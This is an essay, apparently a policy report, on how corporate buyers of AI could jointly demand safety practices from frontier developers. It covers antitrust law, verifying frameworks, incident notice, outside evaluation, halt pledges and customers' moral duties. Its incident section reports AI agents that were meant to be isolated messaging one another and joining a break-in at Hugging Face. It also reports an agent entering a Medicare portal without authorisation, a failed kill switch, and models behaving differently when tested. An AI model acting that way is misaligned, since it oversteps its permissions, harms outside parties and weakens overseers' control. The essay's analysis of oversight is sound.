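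The second of the six conditions is harder to meet because outside testing is firm-wide. Buyers who never joined would have no duty to comply, but they too would have to wait until the model had been tested. A developer could call this an indirect obligation, and the coalition could reply that the developer had chosen to accept the standard.

If the agreement needed an exemption, the coalition would also have to show that buyers could not get the testing without the agreement. A single $5 million customer clearly couldn't get it alone. But the Commission doesn't consider an agreement indispensable for achieving what the law already requires, and the EU's AI Act already makes developers of the most powerful models evaluate them and report serious incidents to regulators. The coalition should therefore ask for more than the Act requires, such as independent evaluators or direct notice to customers.

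### One coalition under three laws

A coalition with members in the US, the EU and the UK would have to follow the strictest rule on each point. A refusal to buy is usually riskier in the United States, while agreeing privately and then negotiating separately may be riskier in Europe. The safest design under all three laws is an open standard that each company decides for itself whether to use. A pooled purchase would also be fairly safe if the members negotiated openly and could still buy elsewhere.

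The penalties differ as well. In Europe, a developer could normally claim only its actual loss, not three times as much, and members that paid more than their share could seek contributions from the others. However, the Commission and the CMA can each fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, regardless of how much it spends on AI. For a company with a turnover of $2 billion, each fine could reach $200 million.

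Organising the refusal only in Europe might not avoid American law. The Sherman Act can apply to foreign conduct that directly and substantially harms an American company's exports, and Anthropic and OpenAI both sell from the United States. European members could still negotiate jointly while American members adopted the standard alone, but the two groups should not coordinate a refusal.

A coalition may get an answer sooner from the European Commission than from US authorities. APM Terminals waited less than seven months, while the universities' clothing programme took years to get its letter. But the Commission's letter does not bind courts, and A&L Goodbody note that it applies only to the facts the Commission considered. A coalition that later added a new condition might have to ask again.

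## Which safety practices can buyers verify?

An open standard carries the least legal risk, but it helps buyers only if they can tell which developers meet it. A customer may use a model for years and still learn little about how carefully the developer trained it.

### Why safe training is a credence good

Shoppers can judge a shirt's colour before they buy it and a restaurant's cooking after one meal. In 1973, the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni pointed out that some things are hard to judge even after paying for them. If a car runs well after a mechanic replaces a part, the driver may never know whether the old part would have lasted. Economists call such products credence goods, because the buyer has to trust the seller.

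Customers soon find out whether a model writes good code, but not whether careful training made a rare disaster less likely. Suppose a careless developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and a careful one has a 0.5% chance. Over ten years, the careless developer has about a 90% chance of avoiding disaster and the careful one about a 95% chance. If a buyer starts out thinking its developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, ten years without a disaster should raise its estimate that the developer is careful from 50% to only about 51%.

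When buyers can't check safety claims, developers have less reason to be careful, because a careless competitor can make the same claims and spend the savings on something customers notice. Buyers of other credence goods rely on people with access they lack, such as meat inspectors and financial auditors. AI buyers need this help more for some conditions than for others.

### Reading a safety framework

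Sample condition (a), a published safety framework with reports on compliance, is the easiest to check. An analyst can read the framework in a day or two, save a copy and compare it with the next version. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

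However, a developer can word its framework so loosely that a buyer would struggle to prove a breach. In its framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", but OpenAI decides what is sufficient. xAI's framework describes thresholds that the company "may utilize".

A coalition's standard could therefore require a framework to include details such as a measurable threshold for each danger, the test for it, and the name of whoever decides what happens next. Anyone could check whether these were there. The compliance report is much harder to check, because a developer that skipped a test can leave it out of the report. A signed statement from a senior executive would help a little, since a customer might be able to sue if it turned out to be false.

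### When customers learned of two breaches

During a security test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

The detailed accounts appeared on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

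No customer could have discovered this by using OpenAI's products. But Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the attack.

The public waited longer, 97 days, to hear about another breach. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI says it learned of this only in August and found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* reports that the company told the government in September and later apologised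 for its slow response. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

Sample condition (b), notice of serious incidents within 72 hours, would have helped only if carefully drafted. If the 72 hours had started with the Medicare breach, they would have run out on 21 June, more than a month before OpenAI says it knew. If they had started when OpenAI discovered the breach, customers would have heard in August or, at the latest, early September. Counting from discovery is more realistic, but it also gives a developer a reason not to look hard for incidents. The developer should have to tell customers how long each incident went unnoticed, so that they can see whether its monitoring is getting worse.

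The clause should also cover harm to outsiders, because most of OpenAI's customers would have received no notice of either breach if it covered only their own data. It needs a narrow definition of "serious". Fladgate cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents exceeded acceptable limits, and no customer could read that many notices. The definition might include unauthorised access to an outside computer system, theft of a model and a failed attempt to shut one down.

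Incident notices take almost no effort for a customer to receive, but a developer can cheat by saying nothing. Buyers then have to wait for a victim, journalist, employee or government to reveal the incident. If each hidden incident has an independent 50% chance of surfacing, a developer that hides four has only about a 6% chance of keeping them all secret.

At those odds, the penalty for hiding an incident must be more than twice what the developer saves by staying silent. If silence saves it $10 million in lost business, the penalties must total more than $20 million. A customer with a $5 million contract could not demand that much alone, but 1,000 customers could reach that total if each contract provided for a refund of slightly more than $20,000.

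### What an evaluator needs to see

Buyers can confirm with the evaluator that outside testing, sample condition (c), took place. But the developer may have given the evaluator only brief access to an unfinished model, or stopped it from publishing anything unflattering.

The evaluator should therefore sign a public statement that gives:

- the version of the model it tested, and the dates
- whether the developer turned off the model's safeguards, so that the evaluator could see what a determined attacker might get from it
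- any tests that the developer refused to allow
- any money or other work the evaluator receives from the developer.

The statement would add little to the cost of a thorough test, assumed earlier to be $1 million. Some developers already answer similar questions. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute surveyed nine companies about their financial, governance and commercial ties to outside evaluators, and five returned the survey.

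Coalition members could also check some results themselves. If the evaluator finds that the model refuses 98 of 100 improper requests, members can send the same requests to the service they buy. If the service refuses only 80, the developer may have changed the model or its filters after the test. These checks wouldn't reveal dangerous abilities that only specialists can test for. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so even an honest evaluation by a good firm leaves some doubt.

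### A promise that nobody has tested

A developer that has promised to halt at a danger threshold, as in sample condition (d), may go years without halting. Buyers cannot tell from outside whether none of its models has reached the threshold or one did and the developer carried on.

To tell them apart, someone would need to see test results and training records as the developer produces them. The developer could still avoid a halt by postponing the decisive test, raising the threshold or declaring its safeguards adequate. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but their proposals don't rule out these tactics. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, points out that the proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

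Customers can see some of the halts AI companies make for safety reasons. At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns, according to Fladgate. Anyone could confirm that the model didn't go on sale, but customers had no way to check whether OpenAI was still using it internally.

The developer also has to be technically able to halt a model. Fladgate describes an incident on 20 September in which an automated kill switch failed and the model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. A coalition could ask for several shutdown drills a year with an outside observer. A drill would show that the developer can stop a model, but not that it would do so when stopping costs billions of dollars.

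### Have developers kept their promises?

In 2023, the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them a year later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, then searched for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

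The 16 companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. They did worst on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, with an average of 17% and 11 companies scoring zero.

A zero means that the researchers couldn't find enough public evidence that a company had kept its promise. A company that scored zero for securing its model weights may still protect them well and have good reasons not to describe how. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so the scores are a better guide to what outsiders can verify than to what companies do.

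Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did because of a commitment, perhaps six months after making it. Otherwise, a developer could take credit for work it would have done anyway, much as some RE100 members claim power from wind farms that would exist without them.

The AI Safety Index is more recent and covers more than formal commitments. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ in the category for extreme risks from future systems.

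These grades aren't precise enough for a coalition to use as a pass mark. The Future of Life Institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Each expert decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence. Companies also got credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, though a careful developer might oppose such a ban. *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (eWeek, 2026) notes that the grades don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

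The evidence on promises to halt is more discouraging. In December 2025, METR compared the 12 published frameworks and found that eight set conditions for halting development. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that four of these eight companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that this voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have a lasting replacement.

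Anthropic changed its safety policy in February 2026, on the day of the Pentagon's ultimatum. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A customer that had chosen Anthropic partly for its old pledge could only read about the change. A contract could name a dated version of the policy and let the customer leave without penalty if the developer weakens it. Such a term would be easy to enforce because both versions are public.

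### Who could look inside

Several kinds of outside scrutiny are on offer, though many are still plans or promises. In September, Amodei proposed giving third-party evaluators permanent access to developers to verify safety measures. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). These embedded evaluators are the most promising option for condition (d) because they might see a threshold crossed before any release, but over time they may grow close to the people they work beside.

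Elon Musk suggested that competing developers test one another's models. They have the expertise, but a developer could gain by delaying a rival's model, or might go easy on a rival that will test its own model next.

On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord that calls for independent audits, stronger internal controls and a board committee to review progress. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. In November, Anthropic, OpenAI and eight other companies signed the "Paris call", agreeing to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* says that Google and Meta had not signed and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

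Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning their own standards body. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, in September they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and decide who qualifies as an auditor. The founders had not agreed whether it would test models itself.

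*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) compares the planned body with FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. But FINRA answers to a government regulator, and most brokers can't trade with the public unless they join. A developer could presumably leave the new body if it disliked a ruling. Cohere, a smaller rival, objected that the body would be a "cartel", according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026). The body's rules could still save a coalition a lot of drafting, as long as someone outside the body chooses the auditors.

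A management-system certificate is available sooner. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage its AI, for example by assigning responsibility for risks. An auditor can check whether a developer follows these procedures, but a developer that follows them can still build a dangerous model. Developers also normally hire their own certifiers, the arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat.

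Governments could require access that a coalition would have to negotiate for. Illinois is due to require audits from 2028. California's auditor registry could help buyers find candidates, though being listed doesn't give an auditor access to a developer's offices. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), lawmakers from New York, Illinois and California concede that AI will probably advance faster than governments act. They ask developers to agree on a pacing plan that third parties can verify.

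After the Medicare breach, Australia announced plans to require frontier developers to allow independent evaluations, publish safety frameworks and report incidents quickly. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government has not yet said which companies the rules would cover or when they would start. Developers would report incidents to the government, so buyers would still need a contract clause requiring developers to notify them promptly.

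| Kind of scrutiny | Access | Independence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Permanent, if developers keep their word | Weak if the developer chooses and pays them | Depends on their contract |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Depends on what each developer allows | Outside firms, but with no regulator behind them | No outsider can compel it |
| Developers' standards body | Undecided | Weak, because developers founded it | Planned rules for reporting incidents |
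| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Procedures and records | The developer usually pays | Usually the certificate, without the full audit |
| Australia's proposed regulator | Independent evaluations, required by law | Strong | Safety frameworks |

### What a coalition could enforce now

Members could put most of conditions (a) and (b) into their next contracts without creating a new institution. They can check the contents of a developer's framework themselves and leave if the developer weakens it. They can't detect every hidden incident, but a refund for each hidden incident that later surfaces gives the developer a reason to report promptly.

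Buyers could also enforce a modest version of (c) by refusing to renew unless a named evaluator confirms what it tested and what access it had. Thorough testing of every new model would require more evaluators than now exist, and training them will take time, so a coalition might pay for capacity in advance. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a professional body has already asked who will be qualified to test models and investigate incidents. A planned certification service in Eswatini will depend on validated methods, qualified staff and accreditation, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre*.

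Customers can't yet enforce condition (d), but they could ask now for first steps towards it, such as a written trigger for a halt, a named decision-maker, observed shutdown drills and notice within 72 hours when a model crosses the threshold. To check the halt itself, they would need evaluators inside the company. Ten evaluators at each of five developers, at $500,000 per evaluator a year, would cost $25 million a year, or 0.5% of the spending of a coalition whose members spend $5 billion a year on AI.

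The coalition could probably afford this, but each developer would also have to give the evaluators access and let them report their findings. An evaluator should be free to tell members, without the developer's approval, that a model has crossed the threshold and training has continued. Otherwise members could keep renewing contracts with a developer that the evaluator knows has broken its promise.

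## Must a buyer help to found or join a coalition?

A coalition that could afford evaluators would still need members, and a company might ask why it should be one of them. Even if self-interest favours free-riding, the company may have a moral reason to join:

1. A careless developer could do serious harm.
2. No customer can prevent that harm alone.
3. Enough customers acting together could prevent it.
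4. Each customer should therefore help to create a group that can, if the cost to itself is reasonable.

The conclusion doesn't follow automatically. A developer's customers are not an organisation and can't decide anything together, so it is odd to say that they have a duty as a group. And no single customer can have a duty to do something that only a group can do.

### Where the duty might come from

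The philosopher Stephanie Collins tries to close this gap in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), arguing that when only an organised group could do something important and no such group exists, individuals can have duties to take steps towards forming one. Once the group exists, it has the duty to act. On this view, a bank might have a duty to tell other customers that it would support a testing standard, and to help set up a body to run one, but it would have no duty to make a developer test its models. Other philosophers, including Virginia Held and Bill Wringe, think that even an unorganised group can have duties. The dispute makes little practical difference here, since each customer has to do something on either view.

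Cripps (2020), in *Individual Climate Justice Duties*, proposes a similar duty to promote climate action together with "motivated others". She argues that people should work out which groups' efforts fit together, choose the one where their skills and influence would help most, and allow for others' mistakes. If many companies want to draft an AI standard and few want to pay for evaluators, a company that cares about the result should probably pay for evaluators. Cripps admits that working all this out could demand more of people than is reasonable. She suggests relying on groups that have already done the research, as a small business might rely on its trade association.

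The anti-sweatshop movement inspired Iris Marion Young's account of responsibility, according to McKeown's *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016). Activists had asked cities and universities that bought clothes in bulk to take responsibility for conditions in distant factories. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), Young accepts that factory owners and managers, not buyers, are to blame for those conditions. But she thinks that everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust system shares a responsibility to change it. In a 2006 version of the paper, she adds that people can meet this responsibility only through collective action.

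In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young sets out four grounds for deciding how much to expect of each participant. For AI customers, they might work as follows:

- **Power.** A customer that spends $1 billion a year can influence a developer more than one that spends $5 million.
- **Privilege.** A company that has profited greatly from AI can more easily afford to help.
- **Interest.** A hospital that would face lawsuits after an accident has its own reasons to want safer models.
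- **Collective ability.** A company that already belongs to a purchasing group or trade association can organise more cheaply than one that doesn't.

Young's model fits AI imperfectly. She described harm that arises when many people follow accepted rules, whereas a developer that skips a safety test has made a specific decision and deserves the blame for it. The model fits the customers' role better, because they may push all developers to hurry by rewarding whichever one releases the best AI system first, although no customer intends this.

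*Injustice and Collectivization in World Politics* (Kahn 2018) suggests why a customer should organise instead of just leaving. Kahn compares people caught up in an unjust system to people putting on a fireworks display, who may go ahead but must take reasonable precautions. She thinks the right precaution is to work with others to change the system, because withdrawing from it would be a heavy burden on each person and probably help nobody. She would blame people for making no reasonable effort, but not for failing.

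### Is organising just as futile?

A sceptic could reply that if one customer's purchases are too small to matter, so are its efforts to organise a coalition. The coalition will almost certainly succeed or fail whatever that customer does.

One answer is that a small chance of making a large difference can be worth a lot. Collins's *Corporations' Duties in a Changing Climate* explains this with an example from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, in which a supermarket orders another thousand chickens each time it sells a thousand. A shopper who buys one chicken has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering an order that kills a thousand, so on average the purchase kills one.

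The same reasoning applies to a coalition with a threshold. Suppose a developer will accept outside testing if customers that together spend $5 billion a year adopt a standard requiring it. The testing would be worth $1 billion to the world after subtracting its cost to the developer. A buyer deciding whether to join knows only that the other adopters' combined annual spending is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $10 billion.

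| | Small buyer | Very large buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | $5 million | $1 billion |
| Chance that its support is decisive | 0.05% | 10% |
| Expected benefit of its support | $500,000 | $100 million |

If adopting the standard costs either company $100,000 in staff time and legal fees, both should adopt it. The benefit of the small buyer's adoption is five times that cost, and the benefit of the large buyer's is a thousand times. Most of the benefit goes to other people, so the argument is moral rather than commercial.

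The small buyer's case depends more on what the others' total might be. If that total is certain to fall between $3 billion and $4.5 billion, another $5 million can't bring it to $5 billion, so the small buyer's expected benefit is zero. The large buyer would still have a one-in-three chance of being decisive.

A company that organises can also bring in other companies' spending. If the small buyer recruited ten similar companies that would otherwise have stayed out, its chance of being decisive in the original example would rise from 0.05% to 0.55%. Cripps notes that the futility objection may be weaker against campaigning than against cutting one's own emissions, and this is probably one reason why.

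Even so, an expected benefit doesn't establish a duty. Collins points out that nearly everything people do has some expected effect on others, so they have to compare each action with the alternatives. On the estimates she uses, a single flight does a few dollars' worth of expected harm, and missing an important family event may be worse. A company that could do more good by giving the $100,000 directly to an evaluator should arguably do that instead.

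Another reply is that people can help without making a difference. Julia Nefsky, whose work both Collins and Cripps discuss, imagines 10,000 people who can each pour a pint of water into a cart for 10,000 thirsty men. Each pint gives each man an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice, but together the pints relieve everyone's thirst. Nefsky argues that pouring in a pint still helps if it remains uncertain both whether the men will get enough water and whether enough people will contribute.

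AI buyers need this argument less when a developer has a definite threshold. It matters more if pressure works gradually, for instance by changing what customers in general expect. But as Cripps notes, Nefsky's view only gives people a reason to contribute. They may have equally good reasons to help with something else.

A customer that refuses to organise is most plausibly complicit in what the developer does when it knows about a serious danger, keeps paying and turns down an easy chance to help reduce it. Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) argues that people are accountable for what others do when they intentionally take part in it, however small their part. A paying customer is closer to complicity than a company that has never bought a model, because its money helps to fund the next one. The company that has never bought a model takes no part in training one, so its refusal to organise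 could be selfish without being complicity.

### Founding, joining, funding and not undermining

Founding a coalition is the most demanding option, because the founders pay for lawyers and staff before they know whether other buyers will join. It therefore makes sense to expect this mainly of large customers. Cripps observes that influential people, such as the chief executive of a large company, can often achieve more than others with the same personal sacrifice.

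Joining takes less work once somebody has written a good standard. A customer that depends heavily on one developer may still be unable to threaten to leave, but it could help fund evaluators or publicly endorse the standard. In *Beyond Individualism*, Collins argues that people have duties to signal their willingness to cooperate when they could do more good together than separately. Competition law limits how companies may signal this, so a public statement is safer than private promises among rivals.

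Almost any customer can avoid undermining a coalition by refusing discounts that require it to drop the standard and by not lobbying against the standard. It is less clear whether outsiders should also refuse the computing capacity that members give up. A start-up that has waited months for access does nothing wrong by accepting it, but a large company that could have joined the boycott and instead deliberately profits from it is harder to defend.

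Dependence on a supplier makes it harder for a company to leave, but it often also means that the company has gained a lot from the supplier, so it doesn't simply reduce the company's duty. For climate change, Collins holds that companies' duties grow with their ability to help and with how much they benefit from the injustice. A dependent company could therefore owe more money than others while having less reason to threaten to leave.

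The chance of success matters in a similar way. If a coalition is plainly hopeless, a company has little reason to join it, though it might look for a better one. If success is already certain, the company's joining would not change the result, but fairness could still require it to contribute its share.

### Can a company put safety before profit?

*But What if Maximizing Profits Destroys the Planet* (2025) notes that many managers believe their central obligation is to maximise profits. Such a manager could say that it is wrong to spend shareholders' money on a coalition when the company could get the same benefit for free.

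The law is less strict than this suggests. Columbia Law School's *Is There Really a Fiduciary Duty to Destroy the Climate?* (2025) reports that scholars have found a more permissive reading of managers' duties in some US states and other countries. Williams's *Climate Change and Corporate Law in the United States* (2025) argues that directors may even breach their duties if they fail to set up a system to identify and manage known climate risks. If an AI supplier's failure could seriously damage a bank, the bank's directors could defend joining a coalition as risk management. This defence is weaker if the coalition will clearly succeed without the bank.

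Collins also rejects the idea that companies are incapable of putting morality before profit. A corporation by definition aims to make a profit, but not necessarily as much profit as possible.

Competitive loss is a better objection. A company with $100 million in annual profit can absorb a $400,000 bill for switching developers, but for a company with $2 million the bill is a fifth of its profit, and its rivals may not have to pay it. The loss could be much larger if those rivals adopt a better model that the company has refused. Collins argues in *How Much Can We Ask of Collective Agents?* that moral obligations are never too demanding for organisations such as businesses, even if meeting them would be too demanding for their members. This seems too strong for AI buyers, because employees who lose their jobs have claims of their own, but it is a useful warning against treating a dip in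 profit as a personal hardship.

### Who elected the customers?

The most serious objection is that even a coalition that worked perfectly could let a few hundred companies decide when a model used by hundreds of millions of people goes on sale. Most of those people would have no vote in the coalition and no way to remove its leaders. Companies with larger AI budgets would have more say.

These companies might also weigh the risks differently from everyone else. A patient waiting for a treatment that a stronger model could help discover might accept a risk that a bank would not. A legislature can hear from both, and voters can replace its members if they dislike the result. A coalition that used its power over testing could later use that power to demand models that favour its members' politics or commercial interests. Its success might also delay legislation, because officials could claim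 that the market had solved the problem.

In 1970, the economist Milton Friedman made the related complaint that executives who spend shareholders' money on social goals are in effect imposing taxes and deciding how to spend them, which he considered a job for elected governments.

Defenders of coalitions can reply that buyers already shape AI models, whether or not they mean to, so a company that buys as usual isn't neutral. Ordinary customers are unelected too, and when they reward speed and low prices, developers have less reason to spend time on testing.

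This is a good reply to the view that unorganised buying is harmless, but it doesn't give a coalition the right to govern. A coalition would use its power deliberately, so it has more to justify than millions of separate buyers, whose purchases influence developers without anyone being in control.

The philosopher Waheed Hussain suggested in 2012 that consumers might justify such power by treating their campaign as a step towards legislation rather than a substitute for it, choosing their aims through a representative and open process, and leaving people's basic liberties alone. An AI coalition could give seats to people who don't buy AI, publish its reasons, and let its condition lapse once a law addresses the same issue.

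The democratic objection has little force against sample condition (b), prompt notice of incidents, because that condition mostly affects the companies that sign the contract. It is much stronger against (d), a halt at a danger threshold, because a halt could keep a model from everyone. Buyers that want (d) might do better to lobby together for a law, and joint lobbying also carries less antitrust risk in the United States. If legislators are too slow, a coalition could press for outside testing in the meantime, since the results would give legislators better evidence.

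### When membership becomes an excuse

Suppose a company spends $5 million a year with a developer and pays $20,000 to belong to a coalition. The coalition asks only for a published safety framework, which the developer already has. Membership hasn't changed anything, so it can't excuse the purchases.

A company can better justify buying while it organises if the coalition has a realistic plan. Its current spending gives it something to withhold, and on Kahn's view morality doesn't require it to stop buying on its own when that would achieve little. But in *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms*, Placani (2024) uses Cripps's own account of responsibility to argue that individuals also have a primary duty to cut their emissions. An AI customer persuaded by this might support the coalition and still move some of its work to a more careful developer immediately.

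A company is still responsible after it joins a coalition. Kahn thinks members must keep watching the group they have formed and push it to do its job. The Fair Labor Association shows why, since brands could belong to it for years while its audits found few violations of workers' right to organise.

A company is using membership as a cover if it advertises that membership while working to keep the coalition weak, for example by voting against every deadline. A company that argues for a stricter condition and loses isn't to blame for how the others voted. But if it keeps losing, it should consider whether its dues and name are making a weak coalition look credible, and whether a stricter coalition could make better use of them.
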